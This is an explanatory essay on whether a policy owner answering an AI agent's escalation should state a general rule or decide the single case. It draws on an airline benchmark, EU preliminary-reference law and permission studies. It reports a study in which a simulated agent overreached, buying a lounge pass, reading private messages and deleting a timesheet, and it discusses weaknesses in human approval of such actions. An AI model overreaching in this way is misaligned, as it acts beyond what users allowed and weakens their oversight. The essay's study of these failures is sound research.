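# When an AI agent escalates a policy question: should the policy owner state a general interpretation or decide the case?

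## What are the two designs, and what does each leave to the agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, such as those for looking up a booking, changing it and charging a card. Organizations that deploy agents usually give them a written policy, but no policy covers every case. When the policy leaves a case open, the agent can guess, refuse, or ask the *policy owner*, the person or office with authority to say what the policy means. In an *escalation*, the agent stops and asks the policy owner instead of deciding alone.

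The policy owner can give a *general answer*, which states what the rule means for a whole class of cases, or an *instance ruling*, which decides what the agent may do in the one case it has brought. A general answer leaves the agent to do the *application*, meaning the step of deciding whether the facts of a particular case fall under the rule as interpreted. With an instance ruling, the owner has already done this step.

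No published experiment seems to compare the two designs with a real policy owner. Any comparison therefore has to rely on related evidence from agent benchmarks, studies of how people grant permissions to agents, and legal systems in which one body interprets a rule and another applies it.

### The basic-economy ticket

In one part of the customer-service benchmark *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), for example, an AI agent works the service desk of a fictional airline, and a second language model plays the customer. The airline sells basic economy, economy and business, and its policy defines basic economy as a class "completely distinct" from economy. The clause on changing flights bars the agent from modifying basic-economy flights but allows it to modify other bookings as long as the origin, destination and trip type stay the same. Under the clause on changing cabins, all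 bookings, "including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights", unless the passengers have already flown part of the trip.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, finds support in the policy text both for and against letting a customer with a basic-economy ticket upgrade first and then change the flight. The words "without changing the flights" may set a condition, so that the cabin can change only if the flights stay the same, or they may simply mean that a cabin change doesn't require changing the flights. The policy also doesn't specify whether a ticket bought as basic economy remains basic economy after the upgrade. The language models that Cao ran on such cases split on whether to allow the change. Both clauses were already in the airline policy of the original *τ-bench* (2024). In the 2025 version, the cabin clause also bars cabin changes on partly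 flown trips, but the ambiguity remains.

One of the benchmark's customers, Ivan Rossi, encounters it. He has a basic-economy booking for three passengers from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami, and he wants a nonstop flight on the same day. He does not ask for an upgrade, but he will accept one to economy if the agent tells him his tickets are basic economy.

When the benchmark's agent will not fulfil a request, it can either deny the request or transfer the customer to a human. It must deny requests that are against the policy, and it must transfer the customer if, and only if, the request requires actions it cannot take. Neither rule fits Rossi's request well, because the request is not clearly against the policy and the agent has every tool it needs to carry it out. A transfer also differs from an escalation because the human takes over the customer's case instead of answering the agent's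 question, so the agent does not learn the answer.

So suppose that the airline appoints a policy owner and lets the agent write to that person. (The benchmark has no such role, and the exchanges that follow are invented.) The agent could send either of these questions:

- *Does an upgraded ticket still count as basic economy?*
- *May I upgrade this booking and then move the flight?*

Say the agent asks about upgraded tickets, and the owner replies, "No. A ticket belongs to the cabin it is in now." The agent still has to establish that nobody has flown any segment of Rossi's trip. It has to upgrade all three passengers on both flights, because the airline allows only one cabin per booking, and collect any difference in price. For the flight change, it has to check that the nonstop keeps the origin, destination and trip type, and it needs a gift card or credit card from Rossi's stored profile.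 Before changing the booking, it has to list the details and get an explicit yes. The booking software does not check the flight-change rules, so it would accept a change that breaks them. The order of operations can also matter, because the software accepts a new cabin and new flights in a single call, and the owner's reply doesn't settle whether that call is an upgrade followed by a permitted change or a forbidden change to basic-economy flights.

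The agent also has to judge the answer's *reach*, the set of future cases that it governs. Even an answer this short can govern many cases. If a ticket belongs to its present cabin for every purpose, upgrading from basic economy to economy gives a regular member of the airline's loyalty scheme one free checked bag per passenger instead of none. Customers may also cancel a business-class booking for any reason, while a basic-economy customer whose plans have changed generally may not cancel. That customer could upgrade to business, cancel, and collect the refund, which an owner who was thinking about flight changes may not have meant to allow. Cao lists the baggage allowance and the meaning of "business flight" as separate gaps. If the agent cannot tell whether the owner's answer extends to them, it can escalate a *returned case*, which is a case that goes back to the owner because an existing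 general answer does not settle it.

The owner could also have replied that an upgraded ticket still counts as basic economy. The agent would then refuse to move Rossi's flight but could still sell him the upgrade, which the cabin clause allows on its own.

Suppose the agent asks about Rossi's booking instead, and the owner replies, "Yes, go ahead." The agent no longer needs to decide what basic economy means. It quotes the price, gets Rossi's consent, takes the payment and makes the two changes. The owner can find the facts independently by opening the booking record. An owner who relies on the agent's message instead rules on the booking as the agent described it, so if the agent missed a flown segment, the owner misses it too. The ruling covers only this booking, so when another customer makes the same request the next day, the agent has a past outcome to look at but no statement of the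 rule.

The form of the owner's answer determines which design is in use, however the agent phrased the question. If the agent asks about Rossi's booking, the owner can reply with an interpretation that covers all upgraded tickets. If the agent asks about upgraded tickets in general, the owner can ask which customer the question is about and then decide that customer's case.

### Between a bare rule and a bare yes

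An answer can fall anywhere between these extremes. The table lists four forms, ordered by how much the owner settles. The wording of each answer is invented for Rossi's case.

| Form of answer | Example | Who finds the facts | Who classifies them | What the next similar case inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare general answer | "A ticket belongs to the cabin it is in now." | The agent | The agent | The rule, with its whole reach |
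| General answer fitted to the stated facts | "If nobody has flown yet and the customer has paid to move the whole booking to economy, treat a flight change as you would for any economy booking." | The agent, which reports them before the owner answers | The owner, for the combination of facts in the answer; the agent decides whether a booking matches it | A rule for bookings with the same features |
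| Instance ruling with reasons | "Yes for this booking, because the tickets will be economy by the time you move the flight." | The agent, or the owner from the record | The owner | A reason that the agent may carry over, if the organization lets it |
| Instance ruling without reasons | "Yes for this booking." | The agent, or the owner from the record | The owner | An outcome to imitate, or nothing |

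The fitted answer is the least familiar of these, and Cao supplies something close to a real example. Cao proposes adding a sentence to the airline policy saying that the agent should not propose a cabin upgrade as a step towards an otherwise restricted change unless the customer explicitly requests it. This is a general answer because it governs every future booking, but Cao drew it up to fit particular cases, and it works without a ruling on whether basic-economy status survives an upgrade. Cao had in mind a later revision of Rossi's script, in which he asks for the upgrade outright, so the rule is easy to apply. In the 2025 version, Rossi doesn't ask for an upgrade but is willing to take one if the agent raises the matter, and the agent would have to decide whether that counts as an explicit request, or return the case.

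An instance ruling settles Rossi's booking whether or not it comes with a reason. The reason can help with later cases, but only if someone keeps it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a format for this, as part of a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI for recording what people and agents decide when they work together. When a reviewer overrides an agent's draft, the record holds the exact change, the reviewer's rationale and references to the policies involved. CHAP also records escalation as a separate event, so that people reading the log can distinguish an agent's deliberate refusal to decide from a timeout. The organization still has to say whether the agent may use a stored rationale as a rule, and for which cases.

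CHAP also includes a kind of question that falls between the two designs, which Shahid and colleagues call a whisper. The agent interrupts its work to ask a narrow question, with a set of fixed options, a deadline and a default in case nobody replies. In one of their examples, the agent asks whether to read a policy clause conservatively. The question is about what the clause means, but the agent asks it during one task and needs the answer only for that task. The reply "conservatively" could therefore be a lasting interpretation of the clause or only an instruction to be careful this once.

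### Once or always

Users of coding agents face a small version of this choice many times a day. In its manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs a shell command. For `npm test`, which runs a project's test suite, the options include "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", and "No". The first approves a single run, while the second approves the class of commands that match `npm test *`. Anthropic says that "don't ask again" lasts permanently for a shell command in a given project directory, but only until the end of the session for file edits. Refusals can also apply once or be remembered. The code library *agent-client-protocol 0.1.1*, an early release of a standard that connects coding agents to editors, defines four replies to a permission request: allow once, allow and remember, reject once, and reject and remember.

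Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, records a standing approval as a written rule. OpenAI's *Rules* documentation explains that when a user adds a command to the allow list, this creates an entry in a file, and later runs can skip the prompt. Each rule has a pattern that a command must begin with to match, and a decision (allow, prompt or forbid). The rule's author can add a justification and examples of commands that should and should not match. Codex can also draft a rule for the user to accept. This format looks a lot like a general answer with reasons and worked cases attached.

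However, a Codex rule and a written interpretation are applied differently. Codex compares the command with the rule's pattern word by word, which requires no judgement. In OpenAI's example, a rule for commands beginning `gh pr view` covers `gh pr view 7888 --repo openai/codex` but not `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because the second command puts the repository option before "view". An airline agent given the sentence "A ticket belongs to the cabin it is in now" has no such test and has to work out what the sentence covers.

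A permission grants power to act, while an interpretation states what a rule means. Anthropic's *Permission policies*, the documentation for a service that hosts agents, describes a permission policy as determining whether a tool call runs automatically, waits for approval or goes to an automatic check. A developer can grant or withdraw such a permission for any reason or none, and the choice can't be a misreading. Rossi's agent already has the power to change his booking, but it doesn't know whether the airline's rules entitle him to the change. The policy owner can answer that question wrongly or contradict an earlier answer.

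The two designs sometimes overlap. In the same Anthropic service, a person who denies a tool call can attach an explanation, which is sent to the agent with the refusal. In the documentation's example, the person tells the agent not to create issues (entries in a task tracker) in the production project and to use the staging project instead. Formally, the person has denied only one call, but any sensible agent will read the message as a rule about where issues go and follow it on the next call too.

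Permission prompts are therefore decent evidence about things like how often an agent interrupts people and how people respond when one click can end the interruptions. They are weaker evidence about whether an agent can apply a sentence of policy correctly, because the "always" option relies mostly on pattern matching to do that.

The designs differ on the following points:

- How much of the owner's time goes into each answer, and into the returned cases that follow.
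- Whether customers in the same position get the same treatment, and whether one answer can serve for many of them.
- How the owner's own judgement changes with a concrete case in view.
- How often the agent makes an *application error*, a wrong outcome that arises because it misapplies a correct general answer.
- How far the agent can steer the owner through *framing*, its choice of which question to ask, how broadly, and with which facts.
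- Whether an owner can say what a rule means at all without, in effect, deciding cases.

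## Can saying what a rule means be separated from applying it?

The courts of the European Union have assumed since the Treaty of Rome in 1957 that interpreting a rule can be separated from applying it. National courts apply EU law in everyday disputes over taxes, contracts or cancelled flights. When a national court is unsure what an EU rule means, it can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which interprets the rule and leaves the national court to decide the case. Lawyers call this a *preliminary reference*. It is probably the largest working system that gives interpretation and application to different bodies, and its record is mixed. The Court of Justice has always said that it only interprets, but in practice it often goes beyond interpretation.

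### How a reference works

A dispute about cleaning Italian railway stations shows the steps. *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 15 April 2021* (Bobek, 2021) sets out its history. Michal Bobek was one of the Court's Advocates General, who publicly recommend an answer before the judges decide. Two contractors won the cleaning work in 2006, later asked for a higher price because their staff costs had risen, and sued when the railway company refused. They lost and appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. Italian law ruled out a price review for such contracts, and the contractors argued that this infringed an EU directive on public contracts in transport and similar sectors. The procedure then runs as follows.

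1. *The national court decides whether to ask.* Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, any national court may refer a question if it needs the answer to give judgment. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal, such as the Council of State, must refer it, with some exceptions. The parties can press for a reference but can't force one.
2. *It writes the question and describes the case.* The Court expects an account of the facts and of the national law, and can turn the question away without one. The Council of State sent its questions in November 2016.
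3. *Others comment.* The parties, the member states' governments and the European Commission can all send the Court their views.
4. *The Court interprets.* In April 2018 it replied that the directive does not preclude national rules that make no provision for periodic price reviews.
5. *The national court applies the answer.* It finds the facts and decides who wins. The answer also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), a press release on the later stage of the same dispute.
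6. *The national court may ask again.* It can do so if it has trouble understanding or applying the answer, or if new considerations might change it.

The contractors wanted the Council of State to ask the Court in Luxembourg again. They said the Court had not decided whether cleaning was functionally linked to the transport service, and had assumed nobody could extend the contract, whereas Italian authorities often extend such contracts, sometimes indefinitely. In 2019 the Council of State sent the Court further questions, which made this a returned case in the terms used for the airline.

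### Two meanings of "interpretation"

Davies (2004), in *The division of powers between the European Court of Justice and national Courts*, argues that the line between interpreting the law and applying it is far from clear. "Interpretation" can mean either stating an abstract proposition about what the law requires or assessing a set of facts in the light of the law.

His main example is the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979. A German rule on minimum alcohol content had kept a French blackcurrant liqueur off the German market. The rule applied to German and foreign drinks alike, and the treaty article on the free movement of goods does not mention liqueur. If interpretation means stating a proposition, the Court interprets the article when it says that a product standard can breach it even if the standard formally treats domestic and foreign goods alike, provided the standard is disproportionate.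 A standard is disproportionate if it goes further than its purpose requires or burdens importers too much for the benefit it brings. The German court would then have to work out the purpose of the alcohol rule, whether a less restrictive measure would achieve it, and how badly the rule hurt importers.

If interpretation includes assessing the facts, the Court is still interpreting the article when it finds that this alcohol rule, or any rule of the same form, is disproportionate because a label would protect drinkers well enough. The German court can then do little more than check that the rule before it is the one the Court had in mind and give judgment for the importer. Davies points out that the Court can even take over some of the fact-finding, by treating a question such as whether a name would confuse consumers as a question of EU law and answering it itself.

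Some legal theorists have tried to draw the boundary elsewhere, with the national court finding the facts and the Court of Justice classifying them under legal concepts. Davies accepts that a system could work this way but doubts that the distinction is fully coherent, since classifying can also be seen as part of finding facts. For example, reporting that a salesman "pressured" a customer already involves some classifying.

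Davies can still show where particular judgments move from interpreting a rule to applying it. *Buet* (1989) concerned a French ban on selling educational material door to door. The Court first said that such a ban must be proportionate and that France must use a less restrictive measure if one would work. It then reasoned that a right to cancel the purchase is normally enough, but that people who buy educational material are often behind with their education and vulnerable to promises of a better job, and that a bad course could damage their prospects as well as their finances. So France could keep its ban. Davies counts only the first statement as interpretation. He calls the rest a "somewhat shallow" judgment on the facts, which the Court reached without citing evidence or counterarguments. He suggests that the Court could instead have told the French court to consider who buys such goods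 and what is special about them. Courts could also have used that advice in cases about bans on other kinds of doorstep selling.

### How far the Court goes in practice

The Court often gives answers so specific that they effectively decide the case. Davies says that it "apparently" does so in more than two thirds of references, citing a 2000 article by Hjalte Rasmussen on the EU's overloaded courts. This figure shouldn't be read as a current rate, because it is a second-hand estimate from a quarter of a century ago and depends on somebody's judgement of when an answer leaves nothing open. The trend towards more specific answers is less doubtful. Koen Lenaerts, a judge at the Court, wrote in 2006 that it had "steadily" come to give more concrete rulings (quoted in Passalacqua and Costamagna, 2023, *The law and facts of the preliminary reference procedure*).

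Tridimas (2011), in *Constitutional review of member state action*, divides the Court's answers into three types by how much they leave to the national court. In *outcome* cases, the Court gives the national court a ready-made solution and leaves it no discretion. In *guidance* cases, it gives the national court guidelines for resolving the dispute. In *deference* cases, it answers in general terms and leaves the issue to the national court. Tridimas regards the choice between these as a deliberate use of judicial power rather than a by-product of how the question arose.

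*Clinique* (1994) is an example of an outcome case. Germany had banned the name "Clinique" for cosmetics because it resembles the German word for a hospital. The Court concluded that the ban was unnecessary, noting that German shops sold the products in perfumeries and department stores, never in pharmacies, and that the name did not seem to mislead anyone in other countries. It could instead have replied that the ban was justified if the name would mislead a reasonably cautious consumer. Two years later, in *Graffione*, which also concerned consumer confusion, the Court left the assessment to the national court because it could not make the assessment from the documents it had. Davies infers that the Court is willing to judge the facts whenever it feels comfortable with them.

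One judgment can contain two types of answer. In *Gourmet* (2001), which concerned a Swedish ban on advertising alcohol, the Court decided that the ban affected imports more than domestic products, although the Commission had argued that the national court should decide this. It then left the Swedish court to decide whether the ban was proportionate, because it considered that court better placed to analyse the situation in Sweden.

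Facts can also influence the part of an answer that is meant to be general. In the *Dano* case, a Romanian woman living in Germany claimed social benefits there. The judgment emphasizes her three years of schooling without a certificate, her limited German and the lack of any sign that she had looked for work. Passalacqua and Costamagna argue that this unflattering portrait helped lead to a strictly literal reading of the EU directive on citizens' rights, and that reading also applies to more sympathetic claimants. The judges may have settled on the reading first and picked out the facts that suited it, but even then the interpretation did not come from the text alone.

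### Bobek's attempt to redraw the line

The Italian cleaning dispute gave the Court a chance to say which questions it should answer. Since the *CILFIT* judgment of 1982, a national court of last instance has not had to refer a question to the Court if the question is irrelevant to the dispute, if the Court has already interpreted the provision, or if the correct *application* of EU law is so obvious as to leave no reasonable doubt. Bobek thought that the exception for obvious cases did not fit the duty to refer. The Court had explained in 1977 that this duty exists to stop any country from building up a body of case law that departs from EU law. That purpose concerns general rules, but the exception depended on whether one judge doubted the right result in one case.

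He illustrated the problem using compensation for cancelled flights. EU law excuses an airline from paying in "extraordinary circumstances", which the Court has defined as events not inherent in the airline's normal activity and beyond its actual control. National courts then asked whether these included a bird strike, an airspace closure after a volcanic eruption, an unruly passenger who forced a diversion, and a tyre damaged by runway debris. Bobek doubted that each of these was a new question of interpretation, because the definition already supplied the rule and each case only added new facts to test against it.

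He therefore proposed that a court of last instance should have to ask only if three conditions hold:

- The case raises a general issue of interpretation, as opposed to application.
- There is more than one reasonable way to interpret the law on that issue.
- The Court's existing case law does not supply the answer.

A court that only wanted help applying a rule could still ask the EU Court of Justice, but would not have to. Under this test, a court of last instance would not need to ask whether a deer or a naked man on the runway is an extraordinary circumstance.

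Bobek would have judges identify a general issue by considering whether the same question is likely to come up again, in their own court or another. He also noted that a question of application becomes one of interpretation if the national court wants the Court to narrow, broaden or abandon an existing definition, in which case the national court should say so. He did not claim that the border between application and interpretation is clear. He wanted courts to share the same rules and accepted that they would sometimes reach different outcomes under them.

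One of Bobek's own examples shows how hard his test would be to use. In the unruly passenger case, the Court held that the airline could rely on the exception unless it had contributed to the passenger's behaviour or failed to act on warning signs. The words "beyond its actual control" may already have implied this, but a national judge could hardly have confidently inferred the point about warning signs from the definition. A question that looked like pure application had produced a new rule for every airline, and under Bobek's proposal a judge would have to foresee this before deciding whether to ask the Court.

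The Court did not adopt his test. Its judgment of October 2021 kept the three exceptions from *CILFIT* and held that a court of last instance may still have to refer a question after an earlier reference in the same case. As the Court of Justice of the European Union explains, a court of last instance that decides not to refer must now also give reasons showing which exception applies. It need not refer a question merely because the provision can be read in more than one way. Millet (2022), who had helped to prepare Bobek's draft, noted a smaller change in *Cilfit Still Fits*. The exception for obvious cases now depends on whether the correct *interpretation* is beyond reasonable doubt, whereas in *CILFIT* it depended on the correct *application*. The new wording moves towards Bobek's view, but it is weak evidence that the Court accepted that view, because the Court did not take up his condition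 that the issue must be general.

### No sharp border, but a choice with consequences

The sceptical view predates the European Union. In 1921 the American jurist Roscoe Pound wrote that it is futile to separate finding, interpreting and applying the law. Davies quotes him as a spokesman for the common-law tradition, in which judges discover what a rule means by deciding cases under it. A good argument for this view is that an interpretation consists of more words, which themselves need interpreting when unexpected facts arise. For example, explaining that a ban must be "proportionate" leaves open whether a ban on doorstep selling is proportionate, and answering that question decides the case.

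The Court's practice also supports the sceptic. The Court has no power to apply EU law to a dispute, but in effect it regularly does. It also rejects questions that come with too few facts. Jan Zglinski, a legal scholar cited by Passalacqua and Costamagna, finds this puzzling, because a court that left the facts entirely to the national judge should not need them.

But Zglinski keeps the distinction, treating interpretation and application as the two ends of a sliding scale, which seems right. In *Buet*, the Court could have stopped after its opening statement, leaving the French court with much to decide. In *Gourmet* it did stop, and left proportionality to the Swedish court. The sceptic can fairly say that the rule itself did not determine where the Court should stop, but the Court's choice still affected how much the national court had to decide.

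The choice determines who finds the facts. The Court of Justice works from a file, and legal skill can't make up for facts missing from it. Davies lists three cases in which the Court reached its own view of English law on pornography, British policy towards Scientologists and the finances of the Dutch health service, and he thinks it was "flatly wrong" in at least two of them. A national court can hear evidence and knows its own country's law.

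The choice also determines how much guidance later courts get. With the definition of extraordinary circumstances, a judge can at least start to reason about the deer. A bare ruling that a bird counts would help less, although a judge could still argue from birds to deer. *Clinique* gave other courts a finding about cosmetics sold in perfumeries, when a test based on the reasonably cautious consumer would have given them a method. Davies believes that the Court's habit of deciding details makes its judgments less useful as guidance and overloads it with references. However, he sees much merit in discovering law in the facts, because outcomes become predictable once there are enough decided cases. He objects to combining very concrete judgments with a procedure that is supposed to leave the facts to the national court. He would prefer the national court to decide first and the Court of Justice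 to review its decision, so that less would depend on where interpretation ends.

The Court often phrases a specific answer as if it were general by ruling on "a rule such as" the one in the case. Davies considers this a formality, which is fair for the referring court because it has only one rule before it. The phrase matters more for other courts, since the answer also binds them if they face a similar issue. They know that rules of this kind are unlawful, but they have to work out for themselves which features make a rule one of that kind.

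### The same choice for the airline

Suppose the airline's agent asks whether Ivan Rossi can upgrade his basic-economy booking and then change the flight, and the policy owner answers in each of Tridimas's three ways. (These answers are invented.)

- *Outcome:* "A booking such as this one, upgraded to economy before departure, may be moved to a nonstop on the same day."
- *Guidance:* "To decide whether an upgraded ticket is still basic economy, consider whether the customer has paid the full difference and whether anyone has already flown."
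- *Deference:* "Don't let an upgrade defeat the purpose of the basic-economy restrictions."

The outcome answer settles Rossi's request while sounding like a rule. If the next customer wants to fly a day later, the agent can't tell whether "on the same day" was one of the owner's reasons or just a description of what Rossi wanted. The guidance answer gives the agent two relevant facts but no way to decide if they support different decisions. The deference answer is the most abstract of the three and hardly helps. It leaves the agent to decide what the restrictions are for, and the agent asked the owner mainly because it couldn't tell that from the policy.

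The answer "A ticket belongs to the cabin it is in now" covers every booking, but it leaves the agent much less to judge than these answers do, because the booking record shows the present cabin. An answer can therefore apply widely and still leave the agent little discretion. The Court of Justice has given answers like this too. In *Alimanovic*, which Passalacqua and Costamagna also discuss, a mother and her elder daughter had worked in Germany for 11 months, lost their jobs and applied for benefits. The Court had to decide whether losing their legal status as workers excluded them automatically, or whether the German authorities had to consider the family's circumstances. It chose automatic exclusion, so an official only has to check the applicant's status.

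Interpretation is easier to separate from application when it refers to something that a person or program can look up. Davies saw a similar pattern in EU competition law. The Court answers many competition questions in abstract terms, in his view partly because they depend on quantities that it could not sensibly assess itself. He thinks the boundary becomes vague when the issue is factual but qualitative. The airline can easily leave the agent to decide whether anyone has flown a segment, but not whether the customer explicitly requested an upgrade.

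Bobek's question about whether an issue will come up again also helps sort out what the agent should escalate. The agent should look up whether one of Rossi's passengers has already flown to Miami, since that concerns only this booking. It should ask the owner whether an upgraded ticket is still basic economy, since the answer will matter to many customers. Whether the agent may change the cabin and the flights in a single call is also a general issue, though it looks like a technical detail of Rossi's booking, because it will come up whenever an agent upgrades a ticket and moves the flight. The same goes for how to treat a customer who will accept an upgrade but hasn't asked for one. An agent that handles one conversation at a time may not notice that a question keeps recurring, so the owner would benefit from seeing a log of past cases.

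### What a national court has and an agent lacks

Davies's objection of principle is about the division of power between the EU and its member states. A national court has its own authority to decide whether and when to ask the Court of Justice for an interpretation, to find the facts, and to issue the judgment that the parties must obey. Davies argues that when the Court of Justice decides a case under the name of interpretation, it takes over work that the treaty gives to the national court.

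An AI agent has no such authority. It acts only with the organization's permission, and the organization can overrule it or take away its tools at any time. If the policy owner rules on Rossi's booking, the agent loses nothing it was entitled to. The airline can therefore change the line between interpreting and applying a rule whenever it likes, and can draw it differently for refunds and for flight changes. Davies's practical objection that specific answers teach less still applies if the agent can keep what it learns. EU law makes the Court's answers binding on other national courts, but the owner's answer reaches the agent's next conversation only if the airline stores it and gives it to the agent.

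The owner also has options that the Court of Justice lacks, which make it easier for the owner to decide cases. The Court can't rewrite the treaty, and it has to accept the national court's interpretation of national law. An airline whose cabin clause keeps causing trouble can amend it, and the owner can check Rossi's booking record directly.

The assumption about competence is the hardest to carry over. Davies would leave application to national judges because applying rules is what judges do, and he sees "no reason to doubt their capacity" for it. A judge has legal training, has to give reasons and usually works under a court of appeal. The airline can't assume its agent has the same ability, so the agent may misapply even a clear general answer.

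## How much of the owner's time does each design take?

A general answer should take more of the policy owner's time at first and less later. The owner can tell the airline's agent "Yes, go ahead" after thinking only about Ivan Rossi's booking. Before replying that a ticket belongs to the cabin it is in now, the owner should also think about baggage, refunds and anything else that depends on the cabin. With that general answer, the agent can handle the next hundred upgraded tickets without asking.

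The owner saves that time only if the answer settles the later cases. In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, most people who could settle cases in advance chose not to.

### An experiment with standing rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an AI agent in a preregistered study. The 113 participants were US adults who did not work in software. All supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent tidied an inbox and calendar, got its user to the airport and wrapped up the trip plans. The agent attempted 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks, which the study calls *overreach*, and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

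One group approved or denied every action, which is close to deciding each case. In a second group, a language model reviewed the actions first, let eight through, and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group set standing rules before the day began, which is closer to stating a general interpretation. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information), they chose whether the agent should act automatically, ask first, or never do it. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside the four kinds and ran automatically.

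| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving everything, but they did not reliably save time. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Participants who set rules also did not reliably rate the process as less like hard work.

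According to Yan's appendix, the group with rules spent about 98 seconds per person answering prompts, which leaves about 31 seconds for setting the rules. They took about 9.0 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.9 seconds for people who approved everything. The prompts they avoided were probably the easy ones, such as whether an assistant may search the inbox for a trip confirmation.

The participants' own rules account for little of the drop in prompts. Five of the 18 actions ran automatically whatever rules a participant chose, so someone whose rules decided none of the others would still have seen only 13 prompts. The rules removed about two more prompts. By this rough count, setup took 31 seconds and saved less than 20 seconds of answering.

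### Why the rules saved so little

The 35 participants in this group set 140 rules in total and chose "ask first" for 114. The other 26 settled the matter in advance, with 16 barring the agent from acting and 10 letting it act automatically. Sixteen people chose "ask first" for all four kinds of action. An "ask first" rule takes time to set and more time whenever a case arises, because the person still has to decide it.

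The categories were broad, which may be one reason for this caution. "Spending money" covered both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so either firm rule would have got one of them wrong. But breadth can't be the whole explanation, because 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask first" for accessing private information. Every such attempt in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Participants couldn't have known this when they set the rule, and asking first may have seemed sensible.

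Even participants with consistent views often did not set a matching rule. Before the simulated day, Yan asked all participants about two examples of each kind of action. In 22 cases, a participant who later set rules had answered "automatically" to both examples or "never" to both. The participant set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

A policy owner can do the same in prose. Suppose the airline's owner writes, "Treat an upgraded ticket as economy, but check with me if the customer is upgrading to get round the basic-economy restrictions." This is worded as a general answer, but most customers who upgrade and then change their flight could fit the exception, so the agent would send nearly all of these cases back for the owner to decide.

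The 16 "never" rules did settle cases, but they also blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required. In a real organization, someone would have to notice and fix these mistakes, and Yan's measure of time does not include that work.

### Less protection for the same effort

People with standing rules also blocked less overreach than people who approved every action, by an adjusted 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group that had a model review actions first, but this difference was not statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the agent complete nearly all of the required actions.

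The permissive rules caused only a small part of this. In the group with standing rules, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Of these, 15 ran automatically, and participants approved the other 133 when the agent asked. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action.

Those two approval rates are not quite comparable, because people who strongly objected to an action may have banned it beforehand and so never seen the prompt. But this can't explain the lower blocking rate, which includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. In the group that had to review every action, 12 of 34 people let the agent read their private messages. In the group with rules, 19 of 35 did, 17 at the prompt and two through a rule, even though ten people in that group had banned access to private information. People may have felt safer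 after setting some rules and looked less closely at each request, but we can't tell from Yan's data whether this happened.

### What carries over to a policy owner

The figure of 114 in 140 is a poor guide to how often a policy owner would leave a question open. Yan studied lay people stating preferences about their own simulated affairs, whereas an owner interprets a policy for an organization and has to defend the interpretation. The participants also set their rules before anything had happened, for categories as broad as "spending money". An owner answering an escalation has a specific case and a narrower question, which should make it easier to commit to an answer.

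The session was also too short to test the long-run saving. Yan expects the saving in prompts to build up over many days, while the rules only have to be set once. That seems likely for rules that settle questions, but the study also left out the work of revising rules that turn out badly.

Assignment was only partly random. Yan randomly assigned people to the three groups, then recruited more for the group with rules alone because it was smaller than the others. Among the 94 eligible participants from the first stage, only 16 had set rules. The gap in blocking between setting rules and approving everything was 25.0 points in that sample, so the later recruits did not create it. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of letting people set their own rules.

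The mechanism applies here better than the numbers do. An answer that tells the agent to come back saves the owner no time on the cases that come back, however expert the owner is. An organization that wants to know whether general answers reduce the owner's work should therefore count returned cases as well as the questions the owner has answered.

### Predicting the owner's next answer

Instance rulings might also save time later if software could learn from them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts whether a person would let an agent share a piece of data. They first asked 205 people to make such decisions in invented scenarios about health, finance, entertainment and other subjects. Their system shows a language model some of a person's earlier decisions as examples and combines this with collaborative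 filtering, which predicts one person's choices from those of people who have chosen similarly.

The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, compared with 66.9% when it had none of the person's earlier decisions. A history of just one to four requests raised accuracy by 10.8%. This suggests that a short log of rulings could be useful even if the owner never states a rule.

But an accuracy of 85.1% means that about 15 of every 100 automatic decisions would be wrong. Wu and colleagues could raise accuracy to 94.4% by accepting only the system's confident predictions. Their wording leaves it unclear whether those predictions covered 74.1% of decisions or left out 74.1%. If they covered 74.1%, the owner would have to decide about 26 of every 100 escalations, and about four of the automatic decisions would be wrong. If they left out 74.1%, the owner would have to decide about 74, and one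 or two of the automatic decisions would be wrong.

The result also depends partly on comparing many people. Collaborative filtering works because participants' preferences tended to resemble one another's, but an airline may have only one policy owner. The part of the system that learns from an individual's history would carry over more easily. A policy owner can also misread the policy, so a system that correctly predicts the owner's answer may still get the policy wrong.

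Repeated approvals are also weaker evidence of what someone wants than they may seem. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise designers not to treat them as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. They interviewed 18 software practitioners about responding to agents' permission requests and surveyed another 115. Yan's participants with standing rules saw 56 prompts for overreaching actions to which they had answered "never" a few minutes earlier, and they approved 24. The earlier questions had generally stated that the user had not asked for the action, while the prompts did not, which may explain some of the change.

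A log of rulings could still help the owner draft a general answer. After the tenth similar approval, software could propose a rule for the owner to confirm or correct. Yan suggests something like this for messages, where the system could suggest a rule for a single recipient after repeated approvals for that recipient. The owner would still spend some time on the rule, but would have ten real cases to work from.

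### Several agents waiting for one person

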